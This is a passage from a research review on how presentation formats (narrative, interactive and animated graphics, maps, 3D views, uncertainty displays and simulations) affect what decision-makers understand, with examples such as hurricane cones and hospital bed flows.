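Sarma and Kay, in *Tell don't just show*, separated interaction from explanation. They made four versions of each of four professional graphics, which covered gun deaths, carbon dioxide, measles and the cost of healthcare. One version had a narrative (short pieces of text in a fixed order), one allowed free exploration, one had both and one had neither. In the measles graphic, for example, exploring meant changing the vaccination rate and running the outbreak again. Participants were recruited online. Each saw one version, then answered ten true-or-false questions from memory and received a small payment for each correct answer.

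The narrative raised the chance of a correct answer by about 10 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 14.3). Free exploration raised it by 2.3 points, and the interval (−1.4 to 6.0) includes zero. People who clicked more did not score higher.

The test somewhat favoured the narrative, because its ten questions covered facts that the designers wanted to convey, and someone who explores freely may learn other things instead. Sarma and Kay acknowledge that they did not measure this other learning. But their test is the right one for a briefing with one message that the decision-maker must not miss. In the example plan, that message is the rare loss of 100 million, and it would be a mistake to rely on the decision-maker finding it by exploring.

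*Promises and Pitfalls* (Greussing and Boomgaarden, 2021) reports an experiment in which interaction did harm. The researchers gave 293 Austrians a news article on how a slowdown of Atlantic currents would affect Europe's climate. One group got plain text. For the other two groups, the researchers moved one paragraph into a graphic. One of these groups had to click on icons to open the paragraph's four pieces of text, and the other had to drag a slider through a 50-frame animation with the text as subtitles. All three versions contained the same information.

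| Version | Memory for the paragraph or graphic (out of 2) | Memory for the rest of the article (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Clickable graphic | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Slider animation | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The clickable graphic also lowered memory for the surrounding article, even though the article itself was unchanged. The slider's effect on memory for the article was too small to rule out chance. Some participants seem to have skipped the graphic, since 29.5% of the slider group could not remember what it was about. No group saw the graphic with all its text visible, so we can't tell whether the interaction lowered memory or whether a still picture would have lowered it just as much.

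By contrast, Haiyan Jia and Shyam Sundar found that interaction helped. Collins, in *Want to Prevent Misinformation?*, a Lehigh University news article, reports that they showed people data as plain text, a static visualisation or an interactive one, and that people recognised and recalled the interactive version best. The article gives no scores or number of participants, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is. Its illustration shows faces that change from a frown to a smile when clicked. If the experiment used something similar, people could reveal a number with one simple action and had much less to work out than the users of the Swiss sliders.

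The earlier trials that Xexakis and Trutnevyte review had equally mixed results. One trial of medical pictographs found no difference between interactive and static versions, and another found signs that the interactive version was harder to understand. But Blasch and colleagues (2017) found that an online tool helped people identify the household appliance with the lowest lifetime cost better than educational slides did. That question has a single answer, and finding it requires tedious arithmetic on the purchase price and years of electricity bills.

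What the interaction did for the user helps explain these results. In the Austrian article, people had to click or drag to get text that the other readers already had in front of them, so the controls only added work. The Swiss sliders could produce useful facts, but only for people who knew what to try. A tool is much more likely to help if it does the arithmetic for the exact question a person has. The payment system simulation does this by working out the new switch-over date for any delay.

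These experiments also don't test the main argument for interaction, which is that a simulation can answer questions a briefing's writer did not foresee. Readers of a fixed document would score close to zero on such questions, so to be fair to both formats, the researchers chose questions that people could answer from either version. Xexakis and Trutnevyte did this deliberately, and Sarma and Kay checked it in a pilot study. The experiments therefore show that interaction is a poor way to convey what the writer already knows, but they provide little evidence about how well it serves people with questions of their own.

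### An interactive article against a video

*Either Or* (Poehls, Meuschke and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of explaining why climate models are uncertain. One was a narrated video with 3D animation, about 12 and a half minutes long. The other was an article with pop-up definitions, pictures and four small interactive programs. In one program, the user drops balls from different heights and sees that a simple model of falling becomes inaccurate when air resistance starts to matter. Participants took a 20-question quiz and were all invited to take a reworded version a week later.

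Among the 622 people in the main analysis, the average score was 15.1 with the video and 14.9 with the article. Among the 318 who returned a week later, the averages were 14.9 and 14.7. Neither difference was significant. The median reader took about 30% longer than the median viewer. The number of clicks was again unrelated to the score.

However, Poehls and colleagues excluded everyone who spent less than half the median time on their format, because they judged that these people had not made an honest attempt. This removed 21% of the article group and only 4% of the video group, and the researchers say the video would have had a clear advantage if they had kept everybody. The exclusion is reasonable for finding out which format teaches better when people use it properly. But an office that sends out a long interactive article should care about the fifth of its readers who would skim it,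 and busy officials might skim more than volunteers do.

The sample was 88% male and came mostly from YouTube, so participants probably liked videos more than most people do. The best format may also depend on the person, as scores with the video fell with age and scores with the article rose with education. Senior officials tend to be older and better educated than the average YouTube viewer, which would favour the article, but the education trend was weak (p = 0.038) and the study looked at many such relationships.

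Videos may be more useful as a supplement to other materials than as a replacement for them. Poehls and colleagues cite a review of education research which found a benefit of 0.28 standard deviations when videos replaced other teaching materials and 0.80 when they supplemented them. Part of the larger benefit may come from the extra time students spent on the subject. Poehls and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students did better with texts because they could quickly find and check a fact, while those with a video had to rewind. An official who wants to check one number in a video briefing before signing would have the same trouble.

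### Annotated charts and harder questions

*Piecing Data Connections Together Like a Puzzle* (Milesi, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of writing explanations on charts. This technique, known as data storytelling, adds a title that states the main point, highlights the important data and puts short notes next to them. The study had 128 participants, most of them young Americans, and used a plain and an annotated version of each of two maps and two line charts, about subjects such as colonisation and tax revenue. The plain versions had the same background information in a footnote, so the experiment mainly tested where to put the words.

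The questions followed Bloom's taxonomy, the same scale of difficulty that Burns and colleagues use.

| Level | Correct with plain charts | Correct with annotated charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify a data point | 84% | 89% |
| Understand the message | 71% | 86% |
| Apply | 41% | 46% |
| Analyse | 46% | 42% |
| Evaluate | 24% | 23% |

Only the difference at the second level was statistically significant. It was large, and it fits the prediction that words work better on a chart than away from it. A simple explanation is that an annotation often states the message outright, while at the higher levels people need something the designer did not write down. On a chart of the example plan, the note "loses 100 million one time in ten" would help anyone who wants to know the main risk, but it would not help an official work out the probability of loss at which the plan stops being worthwhile.

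Participants answered questions slightly faster with the annotated charts at every level except the first, with median times at most 2.5 seconds shorter. They also wrote short texts based on the charts. Those who had used the annotated versions wrote fewer sentences evaluating the information (0.66 per text against 0.86), though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Milesi and colleagues suggest that people may be less inclined to question a story once they have seen it presented in a chart. That possibility matters for oversight and is worth testing properly.

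### Animation

Studies of animation seem to conflict. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2012) asked 4,198 people to imagine that they had thyroid cancer and had to choose between two equally effective treatments, one with slightly lower risks of side effects. Each person saw the risks in one of ten versions of a pictograph. Two versions were static, with the icons for affected patients either grouped together or scattered. In the other eight, the icons appeared one at a time, moved from scattered positions into a group, shuffled around, or did some combination of these.

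None of the animations was better than the static grouped icons at helping people pick the better treatment or learn about the risks, and most were worse. Shuffling was especially harmful. The animation that did no harm was the plainest, in which grouped icons appeared one by one.

Teaching experiments have found more favourable results for animation. Höffler and Leutner (2007), in *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, combined 76 comparisons from 26 studies and found an average advantage for animation of 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage was about one standard deviation for learning manual skills. Berney and Bétrancourt (2016), in *Does animation enhance learning?*, combined 140 comparisons and found a smaller average advantage of 0.23 standard deviations, though most of the individual comparisons showed no significant difference.

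The difference in content probably explains most of the conflict. Someone who is learning to tie a knot needs to know how the rope moves, and an animation shows exactly that. A risk of 12 in 100 does not move. When the icons shuffle, the movement is meant to express that anyone could be affected, but it also makes the icons harder to count, and the viewer needs the count to compare two treatments. (Animation can also show a series of possible outcomes, which is a different use from decorating a fixed number.)

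Some of animation's advantage in teaching may also come from unequal comparisons. Tversky and colleagues argued in 2002 that in many experiments that favoured animation, the animated version contained information missing from the still pictures. Carefully made still versions have sometimes taught better than animations. In experiments cited by Poehls and colleagues, Mayer and colleagues (2005) found that people learned significantly better from illustrations with printed text than from a narrated animation.

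Most of what a decision-maker needs to know about a plan is amounts, dates, probabilities and reasons, so it is like the risk graphic. A few parts are more like the knot, such as how a crowd would leave a building or a flood would spread through a town. Those parts might be worth animating, ideally with a still picture of the result that the decision-maker can study afterwards.

### What people like and what they understand

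In most of these experiments, people's preferences were a poor guide to what they understood.

| Experiment | Tested comprehension | What people liked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abukmail and colleagues, ear infection | Pictograph slightly ahead | Bar graph was the first choice of 33%, text of 30%, pictograph of 14% |
| Buljan and colleagues | No difference | Infographic |
| Bredbenner and Simon | Video and plain-language text slightly ahead | Video, in most groups |
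| Greussing and Boomgaarden | Text ahead | The look of the interactive versions |
| Xexakis and Trutnevyte | Fixed scenarios ahead | No difference |
| Poehls and colleagues | No difference | Video |

Giving people their favourite format does not seem to help much. Bredbenner and Simon asked participants beforehand how they liked to get scientific news. Those who saw a format they had rated highly generally scored no better than those who did not. The exception was one of the two papers' published abstracts, on which people who liked to read original research did better, presumably because many of them were scientists. Poehls and colleagues found no significant relationship between preference and score.

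Liking a format might still help people remember its content if they pay more attention to things they enjoy. Greussing and Boomgaarden found that participants who thought the article looked good also tended to be more absorbed in it, to think about it more and to remember more. They estimated that this chain of effects raised memory scores for the interactive versions by 0.08 standard deviations. But among people who were equally absorbed and had thought about the article equally hard, those who liked its look more remembered less, which lowered the interactive versions' scores by an estimated 0.12. Together, these two effects offset none of the direct loss, which was 0.45 for the clickable graphic and 0.30 for the slider. These estimates rest on correlations between people's ratings and their scores, so they are less secure than the comparison between the groups.

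Preferences also depend on what people have just used. In the ear-infection trial, 31% of those who had worked with the pictograph chose it as their favourite, compared with 8% of everyone else. In the tennis-elbow trial, the figures were 41% and 7%. If an office asks its managers which format they want before they have tried the alternatives, their answers will mostly reflect what they are used to.

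## Experiments with maps, three-dimensional views and immersive displays

Maps and three-dimensional views use position on the screen to show position in the world, so they should suit plans about places, such as where a town should build a flood wall. An official who has to approve the wall might ask what the valley looks like, whether the hospital stands above the likely water level, and how certain the flood forecast is. Experiments suggest that she needs a different display for each question, and that a written sentence may be better for explaining how certain the forecast is.

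### Shape and position

*Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain* (St. John, Oonk and Cowen, 2000), a study for the US Navy, tested the idea that three-dimensional views help people grasp shapes, while flat views help them judge where things are relative to each other. A three-dimensional view here is a picture on an ordinary screen that shows a scene from above and to one side.

In one experiment, people saw a block made of cubes, either in a three-dimensional picture or in separate flat views. They picked out the matching block from three real ones on a table faster and more accurately with the three-dimensional picture, probably because they didn't have to combine several views in their heads. But when a ball hung above the block and they had to find the cube directly beneath it, they were far faster with the flat views.

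This happens because a picture on a screen records the direction of each object from the viewer, but not its distance. A map shows the ground from directly above, so it loses height and keeps the other two dimensions. A slanted view mixes height with distance. If we ignore perspective, an object *y* km north of the picture's near edge and *z* km up appears on the screen at a height proportional to *y* sin θ + *z* cos θ, where θ is the angle between the line of sight and the ground. At 45 degrees the sine and cosine are equal, so an aircraft 5 km north and 1 km up appears in the same place as one 3 km north and 3 km up. On a map (θ = 90 degrees) the two aircraft are 2 km apart, but readers cannot tell which is higher unless the map shows their altitudes.

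Perspective also leads people to underestimate depth. On flat ground, a field twice as far away looks half as wide but only about a quarter as deep. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, report that people tend to assume depth shrinks at the same rate as width, so they double the depth they see when they should multiply it by four, and judge a field 100 metres deep to be only 50. A large sample of psychology students made the same mistake in 71% of their line drawings.

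St. John and colleagues then tested real terrain instead of blocks. Participants saw 7-by-9-mile pieces of land as a contour map coloured by altitude, a shaded view from 45 degrees, or a shaded view from straight above.

| Task | Participants | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the scene a person would see from the centre of the map | 18 | Both shaded views were faster than the contour map. The slanted view was slightly more accurate, but this could be chance. |
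| Judge whether someone at A could see B | 27 | The slanted view was faster than the contour map, with no clear difference in accuracy. |
| Judge which of two points is higher | 27 | The contour map was more accurate than either shaded view, with no clear difference in speed. |

These differences were smaller than those with the blocks. The researchers had expected the benefit for shape to be smaller with hills, because people who know that all of a block's angles are right angles can correct for some of the distortion, but they cannot do this with hills.

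The shaded view from above has the same viewpoint as a map, yet people imagined the scene from the ground equally well with it and with the slanted view, so the shadows probably conveyed the shape. It was worse than the contour map for judging height, so the contour map's advantage on that task must have come from its colour code for altitude, not its viewpoint. For the flood wall, a map with shaded hills and printed heights might help people answer both the question about the valley and the one about the hospital, though St. John and colleagues did not test that combination.

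The precision a task requires also matters. *Human factors of 3-D perspective displays for command and control* (Smallman, St. John and Cowen, 2002) describes an experiment in which participants placed a chain of antennas across hilly land, out of the enemy's sight. They did better with a flat map, and the researchers think this was because the task mostly involved positioning each antenna exactly. When participants only had to choose the most promising of three ready-made routes, they were much faster with the three-dimensional view. *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays* (Tory, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2006) similarly reports that three-dimensional displays worked well for approximate positions if they included cues such as shadows, but not for exact positions, except perhaps with a good viewing angle or a measuring tool.

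Smallman and colleagues recommend that people orient themselves in a three-dimensional view and then switch to a flat one for exact work. In the antenna studies, people did best with both views side by side. The benefit was small, and the researchers suspect this is because users had to reorient themselves each time they looked from one view to the other. Hegarty (2011) notes in a review that animation can prevent disorientation when a complex display changes views. A presentation of the flood plan could therefore start with an angled view of the valley and slowly tilt it into the flat map.

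### Why people prefer realistic displays

Users in the Navy's studies strongly preferred realistic displays and expected to perform better with them. One prototype showed ships and aircraft as miniature models instead of the usual military symbols, and users were enthusiastic. But in tests of naming, memory and visual search, they identified ships and aircraft better from the symbols. Many real aircraft look alike, whereas a designer can make symbols as different as necessary.

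The models did make it easier to see which way a craft was heading and whether it was a ship or an aircraft. Smallman and colleagues then put the symbols inside simplified outlines of the craft. This hybrid was at least as good as either the original symbols or the models for all four kinds of information they tested.

Smallman and St. John call the misplaced faith in realistic displays "naive realism". They argue that because vision feels effortless, accurate and complete, people expect to take in a realistic picture the same way. People actually sample only a little of a scene at a time and fill in the rest.

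People's faith in realistic displays extends to those that replay events as they unfolded. Smallman and St. John found that people watching a busy naval display could miss changes at close to the rate expected from chance, yet were overconfident that they would spot them. The researchers built a tool that listed important changes in a table, which cut response times by up to 80% and eliminated missed changes. They also tested an instant replay of recent events, which many participants and fellow researchers had predicted would be useful. People did worse with the replay than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones.

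The article summarises the researchers' own studies, including a test of a tool they designed, and gives few details of the samples. Still, based on this result, an official who follows a project on a live dashboard might learn more from a dated list of changes since her last visit than from a replay of the month.

Expertise does not seem to stop people from choosing displays that make them slower and less accurate. In *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) gave students weather maps with varying amounts of irrelevant information. The extra information made students slower and less accurate, yet they favoured the more complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Experienced meteorologists were as likely as students to prefer realistic maps and more likely to want additional weather variables. They too were slower and less accurate with the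 complex maps.

This experiment suggests that an office should not rely on its technical staff to decide how much a map for the minister should contain, though it doesn't show that people generally prefer the worse display, since a third is a minority. Hegarty's review describes a better approach, in which researchers redesigned a weather map for one task, working out wind direction. They muted the colours for temperature, which was irrelevant, and made the pressure systems stand out. People then did the task faster and more accurately.

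### Hurricane cones and tracks

Maps become harder to read when they show a forecast, because the same shading could represent what will happen or how likely it is. The best-studied example is the "cone of uncertainty" from the US National Hurricane Center. The cone starts at the storm's present position and widens along its predicted path, because forecasts for later days are less certain. Its width does not depend on the storm's size. The centre of the storm should stay inside the cone about two-thirds of the time.

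*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared the cone with a set of lines that each showed one possible track. The 179 participants were students in Utah, few of whom had experienced a hurricane. Some imagined the storm reaching an oil rig marked on the map and chose its size on arrival from nine circles. At the centre of the forecast, people who saw the cone increased the storm's size by 0.69 of a step more than people who saw the tracks. Others judged wind speed, and the cone raised their estimates by 0.85 of a step.

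| Agreed afterwards that the display showed... | Cone | Tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hurricane getting larger (false) | 70% | 39% |
| Forecasters becoming less certain of the path (true) | 39% | 53% |

The tracks reduced misreading, but almost half of the people who saw them still missed the display's main point.

The tracks also led participants to expect more damage to a rig when a track crossed it. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs on a map of tracks and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Participants wrongly chose the farther rig in only 2% of trials when the nearer rig lay on a track, but in 44% when the farther one did. A third experiment, which also allowed the answer "equal damage", found the same bias. The tracks are only a sample of the paths the storm could take, so how densely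 they cover an area matters much more than whether one crosses a particular rig.

An AI's flood model could easily mislead an official in the same way. If it drew the edges of 20 simulated floods on a map of the town, she might worry more about a school on one of the lines than about a school nearer the river that falls between two lines.

People also mistake the edge of the cone for the limit of danger. In *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, Henson (2026) cites a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, nearly half of whom assumed the cone contained every possible track. Better-educated respondents were more likely to misread some parts of the graphic, so education may not prevent a minister from misreading it.

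Misreading a hurricane's forecast cone can be dangerous. In 2022 Hurricane Ian moved towards the right-hand edge of its cone and came ashore near Fort Myers, less than 36 hours after the official forecast track had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Its storm surge extended well outside the cone and caused major flooding as far south as Naples. Even a perfect forecast of the path of the storm's centre would not have shown how far the surge would reach.

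The National Hurricane Center introduced an experimental cone for the 2026 season, meant to contain 90% of the storm's possible positions. According to the center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*, the new cone uses ellipses instead of the standard cone's circles so that it can treat errors in speed and direction separately. Henson explains that errors in speed are usually larger, so the new cone has to be longer but only slightly wider.

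A person who believes that the storm can't leave the cone will now be wrong about one position in ten instead of one in three. The change makes this misreading less harmful but doesn't correct it, and it doesn't help people who think the cone shows the size of the storm. The cone also covers only the storm's centre, so floods outside it could still surprise people.

### Ranges that people read as certainties

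People also misread ranges as fixed quantities in displays other than maps. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, gave people weather forecasts with a range that should contain the actual temperature with a stated probability. People who saw a range were more decisive and better at recognising unreliable forecasts than those who saw only a single temperature.

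But some of those who saw the range as a picture did not realise that it showed uncertainty. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli describe forecasts that showed the range of possible values as a bracket around the expected temperature, with a prominent key defining every number. Even so, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. This mistake affected their decisions about issuing heat or freeze warnings.

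The researchers tried dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the forecast, but people made the error at about the same rate. Some made it even when the forecast gave only one temperature and a margin of error after a plus-or-minus sign, although making it then required arithmetic. When the researchers presented the range as text, without the picture, 94% of people identified the high and low temperatures correctly. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) also found in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* that leaving out the picture eliminated the error.

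Experts misread such pictures too. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which a third of professional weather forecasters took a stronger colour to mean more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain. On a flood map, a darker blue could likewise mean deeper water or a higher chance of flooding. An official who mistakes chance for depth might protect a field that floods ankle-deep every year ahead of a housing estate with a small chance of flooding to the ceiling.

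The case for text has limits. Although people misunderstood the bracket, overall decision quality did not differ between the picture and the text. People also misread words. In a German study, most respondents thought that a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. In a wildfire experiment, people under time pressure made better evacuation decisions with a coloured map of burn likelihood than with text, but there was little difference when they had time to think. An official with half an hour to decide is closer to the people who had time to think.

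For the flood wall, the writer could write, "In eight out of ten runs of the model, the water peaks between 2.1 and 2.9 metres. The hospital floor is at 2.7 metres." An official who reads this can see that the hospital may flood and that the figures come from a model, not from past floods.

Many experiments would not detect this kind of mistake because, as Joslyn and Savelli point out, researchers often tell participants that a display shows uncertainty before asking any questions about it. They recommend first asking people what they think the picture means. An office could do the same before a briefing by showing the map to a colleague from another department and asking what the dark blue area is.

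### Headsets and digital twins

The Navy's experiments used flat screens. A virtual-reality headset gives each eye its own picture and lets the wearer move around the scene, which removes some of the ambiguity about position along the line of sight. The two aircraft that overlap in a fixed view from 45 degrees no longer overlap when the viewer steps to one side. The flat-screen results may therefore underestimate how well people judge positions with a headset.

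However, a headset that reproduced normal vision perfectly would also reproduce its errors. Smallman and colleagues argue that if a screen provided all ten of the depth cues available to normal vision, people would judge distance as well as they do in real life, which is often not very accurately. An official standing in a virtual street might get a vivid sense of how high the flood wall is and still be unable to tell whether the hospital is 20 centimetres above the water or 20 below. She would need a number, which the designer could print in the scene.

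A decision-maker exploring a virtual town would also have to find the right viewpoint. Hegarty describes an experiment in which people had to imagine an object's cross-section and could rotate a computer model of it in any direction. Those who turned the model to face the cut did better, but many never did. Similarly, the decision-maker might choose the most attractive view of the town and miss the street that floods first. A guided route with a few chosen viewpoints would help, but it would also give the designer more control over what the decision-maker sees.

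A digital twin is a computer model of a real place or system that its operators keep up to date with measurements. A twin that shows a town's river levels and pumps in three dimensions as they change is realistic about both space and time. The Navy's results suggest pairing such a display with a flat map for exact positions and a written list of recent changes. This suggestion extends findings from flat screens and naval tasks. Anyone planning to brief officials with a headset or a digital twin should therefore test it against a map and a short text, with questions about heights, distances and probabilities as well as the general layout.

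## Experiments in which people run or watch simulations

A digital twin becomes a simulation when its operators run it forward to see what might happen next. People who favour simulations usually say that seeing chance outcomes one after another gives a better sense of the odds than reading a percentage. They also say that running a model teaches people how a system behaves over time, such as how a hospital fills up. Researchers have good evidence that people can learn odds this way if they see enough outcomes. The evidence that people learn how systems behave is thinner.

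### Learning odds from simulated outcomes

*Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2010) reports two experiments on how people learn odds. In one, people with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without a simulation that showed outcomes one at a time. Even people with no statistical background gave accurate answers after using the simulation, and many preferred it to the usual presentation.

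An invented problem of this type shows how a simulation can help. An agency's software flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, and 1% of all claims are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, the software flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 15% of flagged claims are fraudulent. An official who hears that the software catches 90% of fraud may assume that a flagged claim is almost certainly fraudulent. If a simulation showed her 40 flagged claims one at a time, she would see about six fraudulent claims and 34 honest ones, and could estimate the share of fraud without knowing any formula.

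In Hogarth and Soyer's other experiment, participants made judgements about investments using the results of a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes, on average, when another changes. Here too, people without statistical training made accurate inferences after seeing simulated outcomes. Readers of a regression can easily mistake a precise estimate of the average for a precise prediction of a single result. Suppose analysts have studied hundreds of similar projects and are nearly certain that the average profit is 2 million. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10 million, a new project still has a 42% chance of losing money. Someone who draws 20 simulated projects will see about eight losses.

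These experiments compared a simulation with a description that left the reader to work out the answer. A good briefing would state the answer, for example "Of every 100 claims the software flags, about 15 are fraudulent." The results therefore support simulation over a page of statistics, but not over a briefing that states its conclusions plainly. Hogarth and Soyer (2011) make a similar distinction in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*. They favour experience when the description is hard to understand and the experience is "kind", meaning that the outcomes people see are a fair sample of what could happen.

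A still picture may also provide some of the benefit if it shows individual outcomes instead of averages. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) found that people who saw a range showing how precisely researchers knew a treatment's average effect were willing to pay more for the treatment, and overestimated its effect, compared with people who saw a range showing how much individual results varied. In a second experiment, changing the scale of the axis reduced the error, but showing the range of individual results or an animation of single outcomes reduced it more.

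### Watching many outcomes

An animation can show a series of outcomes without the viewer having to ask for each one. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested such animations on 288 paid online workers, 96 for each of three formats. Participants read that scientists had measured chemicals in many vials of seawater. One group watched an animation in which each frame showed the amounts in a single vial, with a new frame every 0.4 seconds. Another group saw the average amount with an error bar covering 95% of the vials. The third group saw a violin plot, a shape that is widest at the most common amounts.

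When there was only one chemical, participants did about equally well with each format on most questions. But when the amounts varied a lot, they estimated the average less accurately from the animation, with a typical error of 9.6 units, compared with 4.2 for the violin plot and 2.1 for the error bar (which marked the average with a line). When there were two or three chemicals, participants had to say how many vials out of 100 contained more of chemical B than of any other, and they did far better with the animation.

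| Question | Correct answer | Average error, animation | Average error, violin plot | Average error, error bars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B above A | 59 | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| B above A | 76 | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B above A | 96 | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| B above A, when the two rise and fall together | 85 | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B above both A and C | 66 | 14 | 37 | 36 |

Someone who ignored the chart and answered "50" to all four questions about two chemicals would have been wrong by 29 points on average, while people with static charts were wrong by 45 points or more. Many of them gave answers below 50 even though B had the higher average. Hullman and colleagues suspect that they didn't know how to get an answer from the chart.

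The question about chemicals that rise and fall together is the most relevant to plans. The static charts showed each chemical separately, without the connection between them. A statistician who assumed that the two were independent would have answered 59 instead of 85. The animation showed the connection, because both lines tended to be high in the same frame. Two public projects that depend on the same economy are connected in the same way, and an official who sees a separate range for each may not realise that they are likely to fail together.

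The participants could see the question while the animation played, so they knew what to count. An official watching a simulation of a plan may not know which event matters. Hullman and colleagues also acknowledge that the easiest display for any particular question is one that simply shows the answer, but they did not test such a display, or a still picture of many separate outcomes. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) later tested animated lines alongside a still chart of many possible lines drawn together and bars with error bars. They concluded that animated outcomes helped people without training judge trends.

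### Stopping too early

People learn much less from simulated outcomes if they stop after a few. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. In a typical experiment, one box might have an 80% chance of paying $4 and otherwise pay nothing, while another always pays $3. One group reads these odds, while the other knows nothing about the boxes at first but can draw from either for free, as often as it likes, before making a single choice that counts.

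People who read the odds tend to act as if rare outcomes matter more than their probability justifies, while people who draw samples tend to act as if they matter less. The largest cause of this difference was that people stopped sampling too soon, often before they had seen every possible outcome. Some difference remained even when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly, so sampling for longer would not make experience equivalent to reading.

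The example plan gains 20 million nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 100 million. A user who runs the simulation ten times has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of never seeing the loss, and some users will see it more often than its true rate of one in ten.

| Losses seen in ten runs | Share of users | Average result they see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | Gain of 20 million |
| One | 39% | Gain of 8 million |
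| Two or more | 26% | Loss of 4 million or worse |

Only the middle group sees the correct average. If ten directors each ran the simulation ten times and then met to discuss the plan, they could disagree seriously because of luck alone. A user would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once.

The success of the animated outcomes is consistent with this. People in the seawater experiment typically watched 89 frames for each set of questions, which took about 36 seconds. Someone who watched 89 outcomes of the example plan would see about nine losses, with less than a one in 10,000 chance of seeing none. For a one-in-ten loss, automatic play removes most of the danger of stopping early. It does not help with much rarer events. If the loss happened once in a thousand runs, 91% of people who watched 89 runs would miss it.

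Even her estimate of the one-in-ten chance of loss would be imprecise. According to a formula from Hullman and colleagues, a perfectly attentive viewer who watches 89 frames will estimate that chance to within about six percentage points 95% of the time. She might conclude that the chance of loss is 4%, which would make the plan worth 15 million on average, or 16%, which would make it worth less than 1 million. A computer can give a more precise estimate by running the model 10,000 times before the meeting and printing the number of runs that end in a loss.

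Wulff and colleagues included only experiments in which people started with no information about the odds, so the evidence on early stopping doesn't show how well it works to print the odds next to the simulation. Doing so seems likely to solve most of the problem. A person who has read "one run in ten loses 100 million" will at least know that something is missing if she sees ten gains in a row. She might still give the warning too little weight after watching so many gains, so the combination is worth testing on the office's own staff.

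### Learning how totals build up

The other claimed benefit of simulation concerns systems that change over time, and people can misunderstand these even when nothing is left to chance. Suppose that 500 of a hospital's 700 beds are occupied. Admissions fall from 60 to 50 a day, and discharges stay at 40. An official who sees a falling line on a chart of admissions may conclude that the pressure on the hospital is easing. But the number of occupied beds depends on both flows:

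> Beds occupied tomorrow = beds occupied today + admissions − discharges

The hospital was gaining 20 patients a day and now gains 10, so it is still filling up and will run out of beds in 20 days. Occupancy will stop rising only if admissions fall to 40 or discharges rise to 50. John Sterman of MIT and his colleagues have shown that well-educated people make this kind of mistake, apparently because they expect a total to follow the same pattern as its inflow. The same reasoning leads people to think carbon dioxide in the air will fall as soon as emissions do. This misunderstanding is one reason for simulators such as En-ROADS, a climate model that leaders use in workshops.

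In a simulation, the official could lower admissions to 50 and watch the beds keep filling. She would get the right answer for this hospital but might not learn the rule behind it. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) describes two encouraging studies. Witt and colleagues (2022) found that using simulations of a spreading disease and of policies to contain it improved people's understanding and increased their trust in advice on social distancing. Herring and colleagues (2017) gave people simulations of different emissions scenarios, who then became more concerned about climate change. Greater concern is weaker evidence of learning, since people can worry more about the climate without understanding that carbon dioxide accumulates.

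Neither result shows whether someone who has understood an epidemic through a simulation would then reason correctly about hospital beds or public debt. Researchers could test this by giving one group an epidemic simulator and another group the sentence "a total keeps rising as long as more flows in than flows out", then asking both groups about hospital beds. If the sentence worked as well, it would be the better choice for a busy official, but if the simulator worked better, half an hour with it might be worthwhile because the lesson would apply to many later decisions.

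Changing the chart might be a simpler way to prevent the mistake. According to Fansher and colleagues, Reinholtz and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw the number of new coronavirus cases each day judged the risk to be lower than people who saw the total number of cases to date. It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth, because a running total can never fall, even when an epidemic is over. The number of occupied beds, however, falls when more patients leave than arrive, so a chart of occupied beds would show the hospital official what she needs to know without her having to add arrivals and subtract departures.

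Risks can build up in a similar way. If each guest at a dinner has a 2% chance of carrying an infection, the chance that at least one of ten guests is a carrier is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Fansher and colleagues review research suggesting that people underestimate such risks on average, although one group may guess far too low and another slightly too high. They add that people may distrust the cumulative figure because it seems implausibly large.

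A few days before Thanksgiving 2020, Fansher and colleagues tested ways of presenting the risk of catching COVID-19 at a holiday dinner. They compared anecdotes, static charts and "narrative visualisations", which take the viewer through a fixed series of steps to show how the risk arises. The static chart made people less concerned, and the narrative version counteracted this. In a second study, narrative versions raised concern about large risks more than static charts did, apparently because people felt that they understood the data better and so trusted it more. This understanding was self-reported, and a misleading explanation might increase it just as well.

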